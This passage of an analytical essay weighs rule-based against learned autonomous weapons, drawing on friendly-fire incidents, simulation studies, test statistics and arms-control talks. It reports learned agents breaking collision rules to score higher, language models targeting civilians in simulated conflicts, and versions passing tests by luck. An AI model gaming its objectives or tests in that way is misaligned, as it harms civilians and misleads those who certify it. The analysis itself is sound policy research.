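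Ten days after the Tornado incident, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the Patriot system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly during the war. It also criticised procedures that were largely automatic and training that encouraged crews to trust the software.

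The Tornado's case is both encouraging and troubling for supporters of written rules. Investigators found a faulty definition that engineers could narrow. But the definition was available before the war, and a reviewer could have asked whether an aircraft on a normal approach would meet it. A solver could have answered that if someone had described such an approach in numbers.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

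Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Super Hornet jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The other passed about one or two aircraft-lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation, which also found that the ship had targeted a third jet without firing at it.

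Link 16, the network that shares tracks among ships and aircraft, had been deteriorating for weeks before the accident, and it went down for about three hours that evening. Equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also developed faults, which the strike group left largely unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) lists several of these faults, including out-of-date video and missing displays, and reports that the people on watch were unsure which functions worked. The two jets were labeled "unknown" when they should have been labeled "friendly".

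The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch did not know about the identification fault, although they should have known from other information that the jets were friendly. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, and found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on information from the ship's systems.

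A correct warning did not stop the engagement quickly. Air Force Times reports that a battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasised a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the strike group and of "forceful backup" (speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake) on the cruiser Gettysburg. These findings are plausible, because Gettysburg and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and a strike group official complained that they had never had the chance to learn from working together.

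The investigators had enough evidence to establish the sequence of events and its causes. Outsiders can check less of their reasoning because the Navy redacted many of the conclusions before publication. The force that owns a weapon may therefore be able to audit it even when outsiders mostly cannot.

The Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents also show that neither trusting nor distrusting the machine is always right. The crew of Vincennes would have done better to believe their system's altitude data, and the crew of Gettysburg would have done better to doubt their system's labels.

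### Reconstruction and repair

Fixed rules let investigators audit only the step in which a weapon turns labels and measurements into a decision. They can repeat that step exactly and separate it from what people did. But they cannot rerun a captain's decision with a correct altitude report, which is why Crowe and Crist could disagree about the same tapes.

Repeating a weapon's decisions depends on records as much as on determinism. The tapes from Vincennes were useful because they preserved the data held by the radar and the command computers, but the display data was missing, and determinism could not have replaced it. A frozen network with a complete log can repeat its decisions as exactly as a system with fixed rules.

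Written rules have a clearer advantage when engineers need to fix a fault. Engineers who narrow Patriot's definition of a missile can run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights, and use a solver to search their threat data for any real missile the new version would miss. If they find one, commanders can debate whether to accept that risk so that fewer friendly aircraft are mistaken for missiles. With a retrained network, engineers would usually have to rely on testing to find missiles it would miss.

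Fixed rules do not ensure that anyone checks a weapon or acts on its faults. Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing for weeks before the shootdown, but the strike group still sent the ship to defend aircraft it could not reliably recognise.

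## How much performance the rules cost

If fixed rules make only part of a weapon auditable, a commander will want to know how many missions would fail because of them. People on both sides of the debate often treat the answer as known. In *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, Husain and Porter (2017) make the familiar argument that there are too many situations to write rules for, but they ran no experiment. Their design also keeps a fixed limit on the drone's actions, because they accept that it may be impossible to guarantee what a learning system will do.

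### Three simulated contests

A fair test would give a rule-based system and a learned one the same mission, sensors and opponents, with as much effort put into writing the rules as into the training. Testers would count wrongful engagements as well as successes and include conditions that neither set of designers had prepared for. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do all of this, and few make the comparison at all. Three simulation studies come closest: *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025), *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) and *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026).

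| Study | Mission | Opponent | Runs | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmas | Four guns defend three zones against 50 attack drones | Drones on preset paths | 500 per method | 52.1% average damage | 40.7% average damage |
| Black and Darken | Two small armies fight over towns on a board of hexagons | A scripted army | 100,000 games on each of five sets of scenarios | 45 points | −603 points; 490 for a learned manager commanding scripted units |
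| Fu and Yang | One unarmed drone gets past five enemy drones to a target area | Drones with a scripted interception strategy | 50 per method | 69% and 77% success | 64% for a basic learner; 88% for the new design |

None of the three studies counted violations, and their simulations offered hardly any opportunity to commit one. Every aircraft near the guns in Palmas's simulation was hostile, Black and Darken's board had no civilians, and Fu and Yang's drone was unarmed.

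Palmas, who works for a company called Artificial Twin, provides the most direct comparison. His handwritten rule ranks incoming drones by their explosive power, their distance from each protected zone, and the zone's size and value. Over 500 attacks, the learned policy reduced average damage by 11 points compared with the rule, a difference that is probably not due to chance. But the published formula leaves out a drone's speed and where each gun is pointing, although the guns take time to turn. The learned policy can use both because it receives the guns' angles and the drones' recent positions. Some of the 11-point difference may therefore come from leaving out these two factors, and a programmer could try to reduce it by adding them to the formula.

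In Black and Darken's contest, learning on its own did worst. They gave the learner 10 million training steps, and its scores were still rising when they stopped. It had succeeded in earlier experiments on boards a quarter of the size. The poor result is therefore evidence about learning on a limited budget, and a longer run might have ended differently. (The paper gives the scripted side's average as −0.9, but its five results average about 45. The ranking stays the same.)

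In all five sets, the best performer combined a learned manager, which chose the area each group of units should go to, with scripts that controlled how the units moved and fought. Rules play a larger part in this design than in one where a rule checker can only veto actions. In the launcher hunt, the equivalent would be a drone that learns where to search but strikes only under its four written conditions. If most of the benefit of learning comes from better searching, a commander could get much of that benefit and keep readable conditions for firing. Black and Darken's result is encouraging for that idea, but they tested each manager on the same scenarios it had trained on.

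Fu and Yang's evidence is weaker. Neither of their traditional methods is a readable list of rules. One, particle swarm optimisation, improves a set of candidate flight paths step by step, and the other calculates the best reply to a rational opponent. With 50 runs, a success rate in per cent must be an even number, so rates of 69 and 77 per cent are impossible unless the researchers averaged something else. By a rough calculation, two equally good methods would produce a gap as large as that between 77 and 88 per cent about one time in seven. The difference in exposure to the enemy is more impressive. The new design was detected 0.24 times per run, against 1.41 for the better traditional method. A basic learner did worse than both traditional methods, so learning alone did not bring the improvement.

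### Good rules and bad rules

Any measured performance gap between learned and rule-based systems depends on how good the rules were. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) reports that an aircraft with a learned multi-stage strategy escaped a simulated missile 80.9 per cent of the time, against 3.3 per cent for one that always made a steep turn. This gap is weak evidence about rules in general, because a single fixed manoeuvre is about the simplest rule anyone could write. A simpler learned policy managed only 34.1 per cent, so much of the improvement came from dividing the problem into stages, which people writing rules could also do.

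In network defence, rule-based agents vary widely in performance. In CAGE4, a competition to protect simulated computer networks, hand-engineered agents beat the learned agents that teams had submitted. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) recounts that result and adds a deliberately simple rule-based agent, which restored a machine whenever it saw an alert about a malicious process. It scored −8,124, worse than an agent that did nothing (−6,792) and one that acted at random (−5,149).

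Comparing a learned system only with the simple agent would suggest that rules were hopeless, while the competition results would suggest that they were better than learning. Protecting computers is very different from hunting launchers, so neither result shows how much performance a weapon would lose by using rules. But a claim that learning beat rules is hard to judge without knowing who wrote the rules and how long they spent on them.

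### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

The best-known success of a learned combat system came on 20 August 2020, when software from the contractor Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0 in simulated combat. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the AlphaDogfight Trials, reported the result, which came in the final. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had invited eight teams to write software that could fly simulated fighters in the trials. According to DARPA (2020), the algorithms were still at an early stage in the first trial, in November 2019. Two months later they did much better against a stronger computer opponent.

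If the two sides were equally good, Heron's software would win all five fights only about 3 per cent of the time. The score is good evidence that the software could beat that pilot in that simulator. It is not evidence that trained software beats rule-based software, because the opponent was a human pilot. Software can react in a fraction of a second and aim very precisely whether people wrote its rules or trained it. A carefully written rule-based program might also have won 5–0, in which case using rules would not have reduced performance.

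The first day of the final came a little closer to the missing comparison, because all eight teams flew against five of the laboratory's own computer pilots. But *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the laboratory's article about the project, describes these pilots as adversaries for the competition, so they were not necessarily the best rule-based pilots its engineers could write.

After the final, DARPA planned to test algorithms on real aircraft and measure how far pilots trusted them. It also wanted to reuse the algorithms in surveillance and electronic warfare, according to Aviation Today (2020). The work moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew with safety pilots on board. An encyclopedia entry, *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, dates these tests to 2024, but the first mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 was in September 2023. Officials announced it the following April without saying who won. The flights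 took learned software from simulation to real aircraft, but they too matched it against a person.

### Readable models that perform as well

In a 2019 essay, Cynthia Rudin argued that engineers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She wrote that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one. In one of her examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used by American courts.

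She reasons that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large group of good models probably includes a readable one. Readable models also help engineers notice errors in their data, so the next version may be more accurate.

This argument is strong when applied to radar tracks, whose speeds and heights mean something on their own. It is much weaker for the picture of the vehicle under the netting, because individual pixels have no meaning by themselves. Rudin's example also involves one prediction about a person who is not trying to deceive the model, while a drone makes a long series of decisions against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

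Engineers can also start with an opaque policy and look for a readable copy, a process called distillation. The copy is usually a decision tree, which asks one question after another ("Is the range under 8 km?") until it reaches an action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard method that works roughly like this:

1. The network performs the task, and the engineers record the situations it met and what it did in each.
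2. They fit a tree that imitates those choices.
3. The tree performs the task. Its small mistakes lead it into situations that the network never met.
4. The engineers record what the network would have done there, add these examples and fit the tree again.

The paper also gives a reason to expect the tree to copy the network's policy well. Networks often outperform other models because they are easier to train, even when a simpler model could represent an equally good policy. Engineers can therefore use the network to find the policy and then transfer it to the tree.

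*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares such trees with the networks they copied. These four results, on standard test problems, cover the range:

| Task | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 488 | 500 |
| Land a spacecraft, simple controls | 233 | 149 |
| Land a spacecraft, continuous controls | 236 | 262 |
| Make a two-legged robot run | 5,023 | 8,898 |

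The trees lost little performance on the simpler tasks, and one beat its teacher, which suggests that the teacher was mediocre. On the running robot task, the tree kept only 56 per cent of its teacher's score. The researchers limited their trees to a size of 1,024 to reduce the computing required, so a larger tree might do better, though it would take longer to read. If a tree of size 1,024 is evenly balanced, a reviewer can follow any one decision through about ten questions, but would have to check about a thousand paths to review the whole tree.

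None of these tasks involves combat, where the gap could easily be wider. Palmas's network receives 150 numbers for the positions of 50 drones at each moment. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time, which is a clumsy way to find out which drone will reach a zone first. Engineers could calculate each drone's time to impact and give the tree that figure instead. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also tries "oblique" trees, which can combine several inputs in one test, though this makes each test harder to understand.

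If a tree controls an armed drone, a reviewer can audit it like any other set of rules. But if the network controls the drone and the tree only describes the network, the tree may mislead the reviewer when the two disagree.

### What the scores leave out

Software can score well on a task by breaking a rule that gets in its way. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) compares ordinary training for steering a ship to a destination with training that also searches for situations in which the ship breaks the collision rules. The ships trained in the ordinary way scored higher for reaching their destination, so they would have looked better in a study that measured only arrivals, but they followed the rules less. In one set of tests they complied in only 35.9 per cent of the encounters where the rules applied.

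*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts violations by language models commanding forces in simulated conflicts. All the models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. These rates are alarming if off-the-shelf chatbots are to plan strikes, but the study compares language models only with one another, so it cannot show whether written rules would have done better on the same missions.

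Unfamiliar conditions are also rare in these tests. Palmas varied the attackers' speeds and routes, but drew them from the same ranges throughout. Sun and Tan (2026) went further in *BVR Sim*, training an air-combat policy only on the F-16 and then testing it on four other simulated aircraft. It won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average without retraining, though they adapted the flight controllers to each aircraft. This is a useful way to test for surprises, but measuring how much performance rules sacrifice would require putting a rule-based pilot through the same change of aircraft and comparing the two drops in performance.

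### Two reports from Ukraine

Two reports in 2026 seemed to offer evidence from combat. On 10 June, New Scientist published a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, that a unit had launched ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He said the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which onboard software found and attacked targets without contact with the unit.

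OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* reports that Kokhanovskyy did not attend the test and that no recording shows the drones attacking. The unit later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten test drones had killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck. Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. *Potrjeno* (2026), from the Slovenian site Siol.net, adds that the drones were not from Kokhanovskyy's company and that the scene closely resembled the results of ordinary Ukrainian drone attacks. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* calls the deaths confirmed, which is too strong because the unit only inferred their cause.

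Kokhanovskyy's account, even if accurate, gives no success rate. Nobody has said how many of the ten drones hit anything, what they missed, or whether they hit anything they should not have. He said the unit expected everything in the area to be dead. Attacking everything in an area is a much easier task for a drone than telling a launcher from a grain truck.

The second report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. If there was no antenna, probably nobody was steering it by radio at the end. But the hardware does not show what the software was looking for, or whether it had selected the people it killed.

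The same commentary points out that neither incident shows AI adapting to battlefield data. Both drones may have carried frozen networks, perhaps under very simple written rules. Nobody compared them with a rule-bound drone on the same mission.

In Ukraine, the Bumblebee drone completes an attack on its own after a person has picked the target, but less accurately than a skilled human, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, whom Glavcom cites, also thinks human control is more effective for now. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

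### Where the two drones draw level

Suppose that good measurements did exist. In familiar conditions, the learned drone succeeds on 80 per cent of missions and the rule-bound one on 60 per cent. In unfamiliar conditions, the learned drone falls to 40 per cent and the rule-bound one to 50. These figures are invented. If *u* is the share of missions in unfamiliar conditions, the overall success rates are:

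Learned: 0.80(1 − u) + 0.40u = 0.80 − 0.40u

Rule-bound: 0.60(1 − u) + 0.50u = 0.60 − 0.10u

The two are equal when 0.20 = 0.30u, so u is two thirds.

| Missions in unfamiliar conditions | Learned | Rule-bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 72% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Two thirds | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| All | 40% | 50% |

Judged only by success rate, the learned drone is the better choice unless most missions are unfamiliar to it. A commander could succeed more often by using the learned drone in familiar conditions and the rule-bound drone in unfamiliar ones. If 20 per cent of missions were unfamiliar, this approach would succeed 74 per cent of the time. But someone has to recognise the unfamiliar missions in advance, and the learned drone may give a high confidence score even for a grain truck it has never seen.

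The enemy also has some influence over *u*. Once enemy crews notice that netting or a ladder confuses the learned drone, they will use more of both, and *u* may rise from 20 per cent in the spring to 70 per cent by the autumn. The enemy can also exploit the rule-bound drone's weaknesses, as it did at the harbour line, so that drone's 50 per cent could fall too. The simulations provide the least evidence for the 40 and 50 per cent figures.

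### When wrongful engagements count

So far, the sums treat every failure alike. A rule-bound drone that flies home with its weapon and a learned drone that destroys an ambulance have both failed, but no commander would consider them equal. Suppose that, per 100 missions, the drones make this many wrongful engagements:

| | Learned | Rule-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 12 | 3 |

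With 20 per cent of missions unfamiliar, the learned drone makes 4 wrongful engagements per 100 missions and the rule-bound one makes 2.2. The learned drone still completes 14 more missions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many successes a commander would give up to prevent one wrongful engagement. If that number is *k*, the drones draw level at

u = 20 / (30 + 9k)

| Successes given up to prevent one wrongful engagement (k) | Learned drone is better while unfamiliar missions stay below |
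|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 17% |

A commander who sets *k* at 10 should therefore switch to the rule-bound drone once about one mission in six is unfamiliar. The learned drone would still complete more missions until two thirds of them were unfamiliar.

If, on the other hand, better recognition reduced the learned drone's wrongful engagements in familiar conditions from 2 to 1, the limit for a *k* of 10 would rise from 17 to 23 per cent. Such a reduction in wrongful engagements is the moral argument for adaptive weapons, but it holds only as long as most missions resemble the training.

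Many people will object to using *k* at all, because a fixed penalty per mistake implies that enough successes can make up for a wrongful attack. The law does not let a commander offset an attack on an ambulance by destroying ten launchers. A commander can avoid this problem by setting a ceiling on wrongful engagements instead. If the ceiling is 3 per 100 missions, the rule-bound drone in the original example qualifies whatever the share of unfamiliar missions, while the learned drone qualifies only if that share is 10 per cent or less. The commander can then choose whichever qualifying drone succeeds more often. Checking a drone against a ceiling this low takes far more than the 50 runs in Fu and Yang's test, because rare mistakes are hard to measure accurately.

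## What testing and legal review can establish

A commander who will accept at most 3 wrongful engagements per 100 missions needs evidence that a drone stays within that limit. Engineers can check the rule-bound drone's written conditions with a solver, but nobody can read its recognition software or the network that flies the adaptive drone. For those parts, the main alternative is to run many trials and count the drone's mistakes.

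### The rule of three

Testers fly the drone over launchers, grain trucks and ambulances and record what it attacks, without needing to know how it decided. If they see no violations in 300 engagements, the true violation rate, p, may still be above zero, and they want to know how high it could plausibly be.

A single trial passes without a violation with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which

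(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the violation rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this limit a 95 per cent upper bound. Even one or two violations raise it considerably:

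| Trials | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

A drone that hits no wrong vehicles in 300 trials could still have an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a force that made 2,000 strikes with it would hit about 20 wrong vehicles. The true rate may be much lower.

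Short tests also fail drones that meet the standard. In the earlier example, the rule-bound drone made 2 wrongful engagements per 100 missions in familiar conditions, under the ceiling of 3. A run of 100 missions with no wrongful engagements would be enough to show that the drone is under the ceiling, but it would complete such a run only about 13 per cent of the time. If testers allowed some wrongful engagements and ran more missions, they would need roughly 800 missions for an even chance of showing that it qualifies.

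When testers calculate an upper bound on the share of engagements that break the rules, only trials in which the drone fires count towards n. Trials in which it flies home without firing provide no evidence about whether its strikes are lawful. If the drone fires in 60 of 300 trials and every strike is lawful, n is 60 and the bound is 5 per cent.

### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the drone will fight. A frozen network gives the same answer each time it sees the same stored picture, so showing it that picture 300 times counts as one trial. Testers therefore have to vary the situations. If they fly ten approaches over each of 30 farms, and the drone tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong at any one farm, they have closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

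Now suppose the testers hold 300 independent trials in the desert, while 20 per cent of the drone's strikes will be over farmland. The bound of 1 per cent holds only for the desert. As far as the tests can establish, the drone might be wrong every time over farmland, so the overall violation rate could be as high as

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

Nobody expects a drone to be that bad, but that confidence comes from engineering judgement, because there were no tests over farmland. The remedy is to run 300 failure-free trials in each kind of terrain, season and weather that matters, so ten such conditions would require 3,000 trials.

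A simulator can run those trials overnight, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. Testers can fly a smaller number of real missions to see whether the drone behaves as it did in the simulator. A match makes the simulated results more believable, but they still do not count as real trials.

Governments have also disagreed about how to test these weapons. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico said in September 2026 that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Australia and Ukraine also wanted the experts' text to call for *realistic* simulations. Britain asked whether simulations were necessary when other methods could establish how a weapon would perform.

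The most serious problem with the formula is that random trials measure how common failures are, and an enemy who finds one can make it common. Suppose the drone misidentifies one ordinary vehicle in 1,000, such as a truck carrying a ladder and a tarpaulin in a certain arrangement. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without encountering such a vehicle. If the enemy discovers the pattern and copies it on farm trucks to draw strikes away from its launchers, the error rate for those trucks could approach 100 per cent.

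Testers can hire people to play the enemy and look for such cases. The rule of three does not apply to their results, because they choose each case to cause a failure. If a skilled team finds nothing in six months of searching, that is encouraging, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate. The rule-bound drone needs this test too, because its camera can produce the same errors.

### After an update

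Every trial is evidence about the version that testers flew. How much it reveals about the next version depends on what engineers changed.

| Change | What the old trials are worth | What testers need to do |
|---|---|---|
| An edited rule | They remain valid wherever both versions act alike | Find the cases that differ and test those |
| A retrained network, frozen again | They suggest how the new version may behave but set no bound on its errors | Replay the old cases, then run new trials |
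| Continual learning | They describe a version that is no longer in use | Restrict the learning, or test the learning process |

Suppose engineers change a rule so that civilians must be at least 200 metres from a strike instead of 150. Given the same facts, the new version never strikes where the old one held fire. But it may hold fire where the old one struck, then keep searching and attack something else. If a replay of 3,000 recorded missions shows the two versions diverging in 140, testers can rerun those 140 from the point of divergence and keep the results of the other 2,860.

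Lowering the required recognition score from 0.90 to 0.80 is riskier, because it permits strikes that the old version never made. Testers need new trials with vehicles that score between 0.80 and 0.90. If they run 60 such trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate for these strikes is 5 per cent, however many thousands of strikes they have recorded above 0.90.

Retraining may change any of the network's answers, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from zero. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn that small changes to the data or the training process can alter a large model's behaviour significantly, in ways that are hard to detect. They add that testing a version can take longer than developing the next one. West and colleagues wanted updates within 24 to 48 hours. Testers would have to finish more than one trial a minute to run 3,000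 in 48 hours, which is possible only in a simulator.

Frequent retraining also gives engineers many chances to pass a test by luck. Suppose they produce 20 versions, each of which breaks the rules in 1.2 per cent of its strikes. Every version's violation rate is above 1 per cent, and each has less than a 3 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 42 per cent. If the army fields the first version that passes, it will often field one that passed by luck.

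Under continual learning, the drone may fly each mission with parameters that nobody has tested. If it updates after every mission, there is at most one trial per version, and a single clean trial leaves an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate. According to Homeland Security News Wire, certification establishes that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one point in time.

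Testers could instead test the learning process by simulating 300 whole campaigns, letting the drone learn during each one, and counting the campaigns with a violation. If no campaign had one, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of campaigns with violations, provided the real war resembled the simulated ones. That is a strong assumption, because the enemy supplies some of the data the drone learns from and can use camouflage or electronic deception to teach it something false.

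### Locked versions and limits on change

The simplest way to keep test results valid is to lock the version. Engineers calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved software and parameters, and the drone cannot arm its weapon if its copy does not match. Locking also addresses West and colleagues' worry that supposedly identical systems may run different software. But the drone cannot learn about a new decoy until someone approves another version.

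Regression tests make approval quicker. Testers run each new version through a library of past cases that includes every known mistake. This is a good way to catch old faults that have come back, but the results are poor evidence of how the system will handle new situations, especially if the developers have seen the cases and kept retraining until the failures disappeared. Testers should therefore keep some cases hidden from the developers.

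Armies can also limit how much an update may change a weapon's behaviour. Limiting the size of the change to its parameters would not help much, given Wood and Hamilton's warning. Testers could, for example, reject any version that strikes in a stored case where the old version rightly held fire. A rule checker that retraining cannot alter also limits behaviour.

Finally, authorities can decide in advance which changes require a new review. Retraining the recognition software requires one, but correcting the map display probably doesn't. For a drone that hunts launchers, authorities should probably use all of these methods, locking the software during each mission and retraining it only between missions.

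Fasano and Silva (2026) propose a related method in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. They observe that weapons programmes mostly write positive requirements, which state what a system must do, and they want programmes to give the same status to *negative requirements*, which state what it must not do under any conditions. They wrote the report at the Naval Postgraduate School in California with undersea drones in mind, because these spend long periods out of contact with their operators.

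For the launcher-hunting drone, a positive requirement might be "find 80 per cent of launchers in the box". A negative one might be "never release a weapon outside the box". Under the proposal, a programme would handle the second requirement like this:

1. Engineers derive it from a hazard or a policy, here the danger of hitting people in the next valley.
2. They trace it to the parts of the design that have to enforce it, such as the navigation unit and the weapon release.
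3. They test it in scenarios meant to provoke a violation, such as false satellite navigation signals near the edge of the box.
4. They repeat the check after every update, even if the update was meant to change something else.

Separate software, which Fasano and Silva call a sidecar container, would enforce the negative requirements while the mission software changed. It is a rule checker and, like other rule checkers, is unreliable when its inputs are wrong.

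The proposal is useful because it gives testers a stable list to check each new version against. But testing alone cannot show that a drone will never do something. Three thousand trials without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, so a "never" requirement needs a proof or a reliable checker. A proof is feasible for "never fire outside the box" but not for "never attack an ambulance", because nobody can define an ambulance in pixels. Fasano and Silva based their study on documents and past cases and tested no algorithms, so it offers no evidence yet that negative requirements reduce mistakes.

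### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions binds many states. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A lawyer can therefore approve an autonomous drone for open desert but refuse it for farmland.

Article 36 does not specify a method of review, a number of trials or an acceptable violation rate. A bound of 1 per cent on the violation rate therefore has no fixed legal meaning, and the lawyer has to judge whether it is good enough for the targets, the surroundings and the civilians nearby. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the results.

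The United States has not joined the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton explain that it has reviewed weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974. Directive 5000.01 now requires these reviews. In the Geneva debate, Ukraine's delegate argued that membership makes less difference than one might expect, since some non-members have effective review procedures and some members have none.

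Directive 3000.09 adds separate duties for autonomous weapons. The main ones are:

- Developers have to show through realistic tests that the weapon works as expected, including against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon has to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask an operator. The drone without a radio link would have to stop.
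- If its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, testers have to check again that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.
- For the weapons that the directive covers, three senior officials have to give their approval before formal development, and three before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times.

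The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of a waiver. A waiver removes a point at which someone outside the programme could ask to see the tests, though it does not replace the tests themselves.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a weapon, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust its performance. They found that the 2012 version of the directive focused mainly on design and relied on verification and realistic tests to ensure that weapons would work properly. If testing is a form of control, a commander who launches a badly tested drone has less control than it appears on paper, even if every order was correct.

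In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, and that deadline passed by the end of September. Wood and Hamilton still described the directive's reviews as current on 23 September, and no revised text appears to be public.

### Predictability in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its August 2026 paper bases the first prohibition on existing law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attacker who cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects cannot comply with that law.

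The Red Cross also asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would allow attacks on a launcher but not on a barn that the enemy had taken over, because the barn is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it, and the enemy may have left by the time the drone arrives. The restriction would also make testing easier, since testers would not have to check whether the drone can tell an occupied barn from an abandoned one.

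"Unpredictable" here refers to a weapon's effects, which can be hard to foresee even when the weapon is deterministic. For example, someone who lays a pressure mine cannot know who will step on it. The drone that flies a random search pattern could have more predictable effects than the mine if it stayed inside a bounded, empty area and had been thoroughly tested.

The UN expert group has repeatedly changed its language on predictability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, would have prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. It also called for legal reviews, realistic simulations and limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements. But some participants noticed that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol.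 14, No. 1*. The July 2026 draft restored those terms and included explainability. In September the experts removed them again, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

Some objections were about what the words meant. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It took traceability to mean being able to reconstruct where a system's data came from and how it reached its output, which has little to do with finding the responsible officer. Australia wanted to add "adequately" before the terms because users need enough predictability to make a lawful decision. Singapore supported such a qualifier and noted that some states were still asking how high the standard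 would be. These concerns are reasonable, but the final text addressed them by dropping the terms when it could have defined them.

The December draft also says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A version of this rule seems to have survived. According to the United Nations' machine transcript, on 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

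The word "parameters" could cause trouble because it has two meanings. Mission parameters include the operating area, the deadline and the type of target, while a network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A drone might keep to its area, its deadline and the target type "launcher", and still learn in flight to count more kinds of truck as launchers. A strict reading would treat this as a change of target type, while a lenient one would treat it as improved recognition within the same mission. The strict reading is better for civilians, but states would have to write it into the text.

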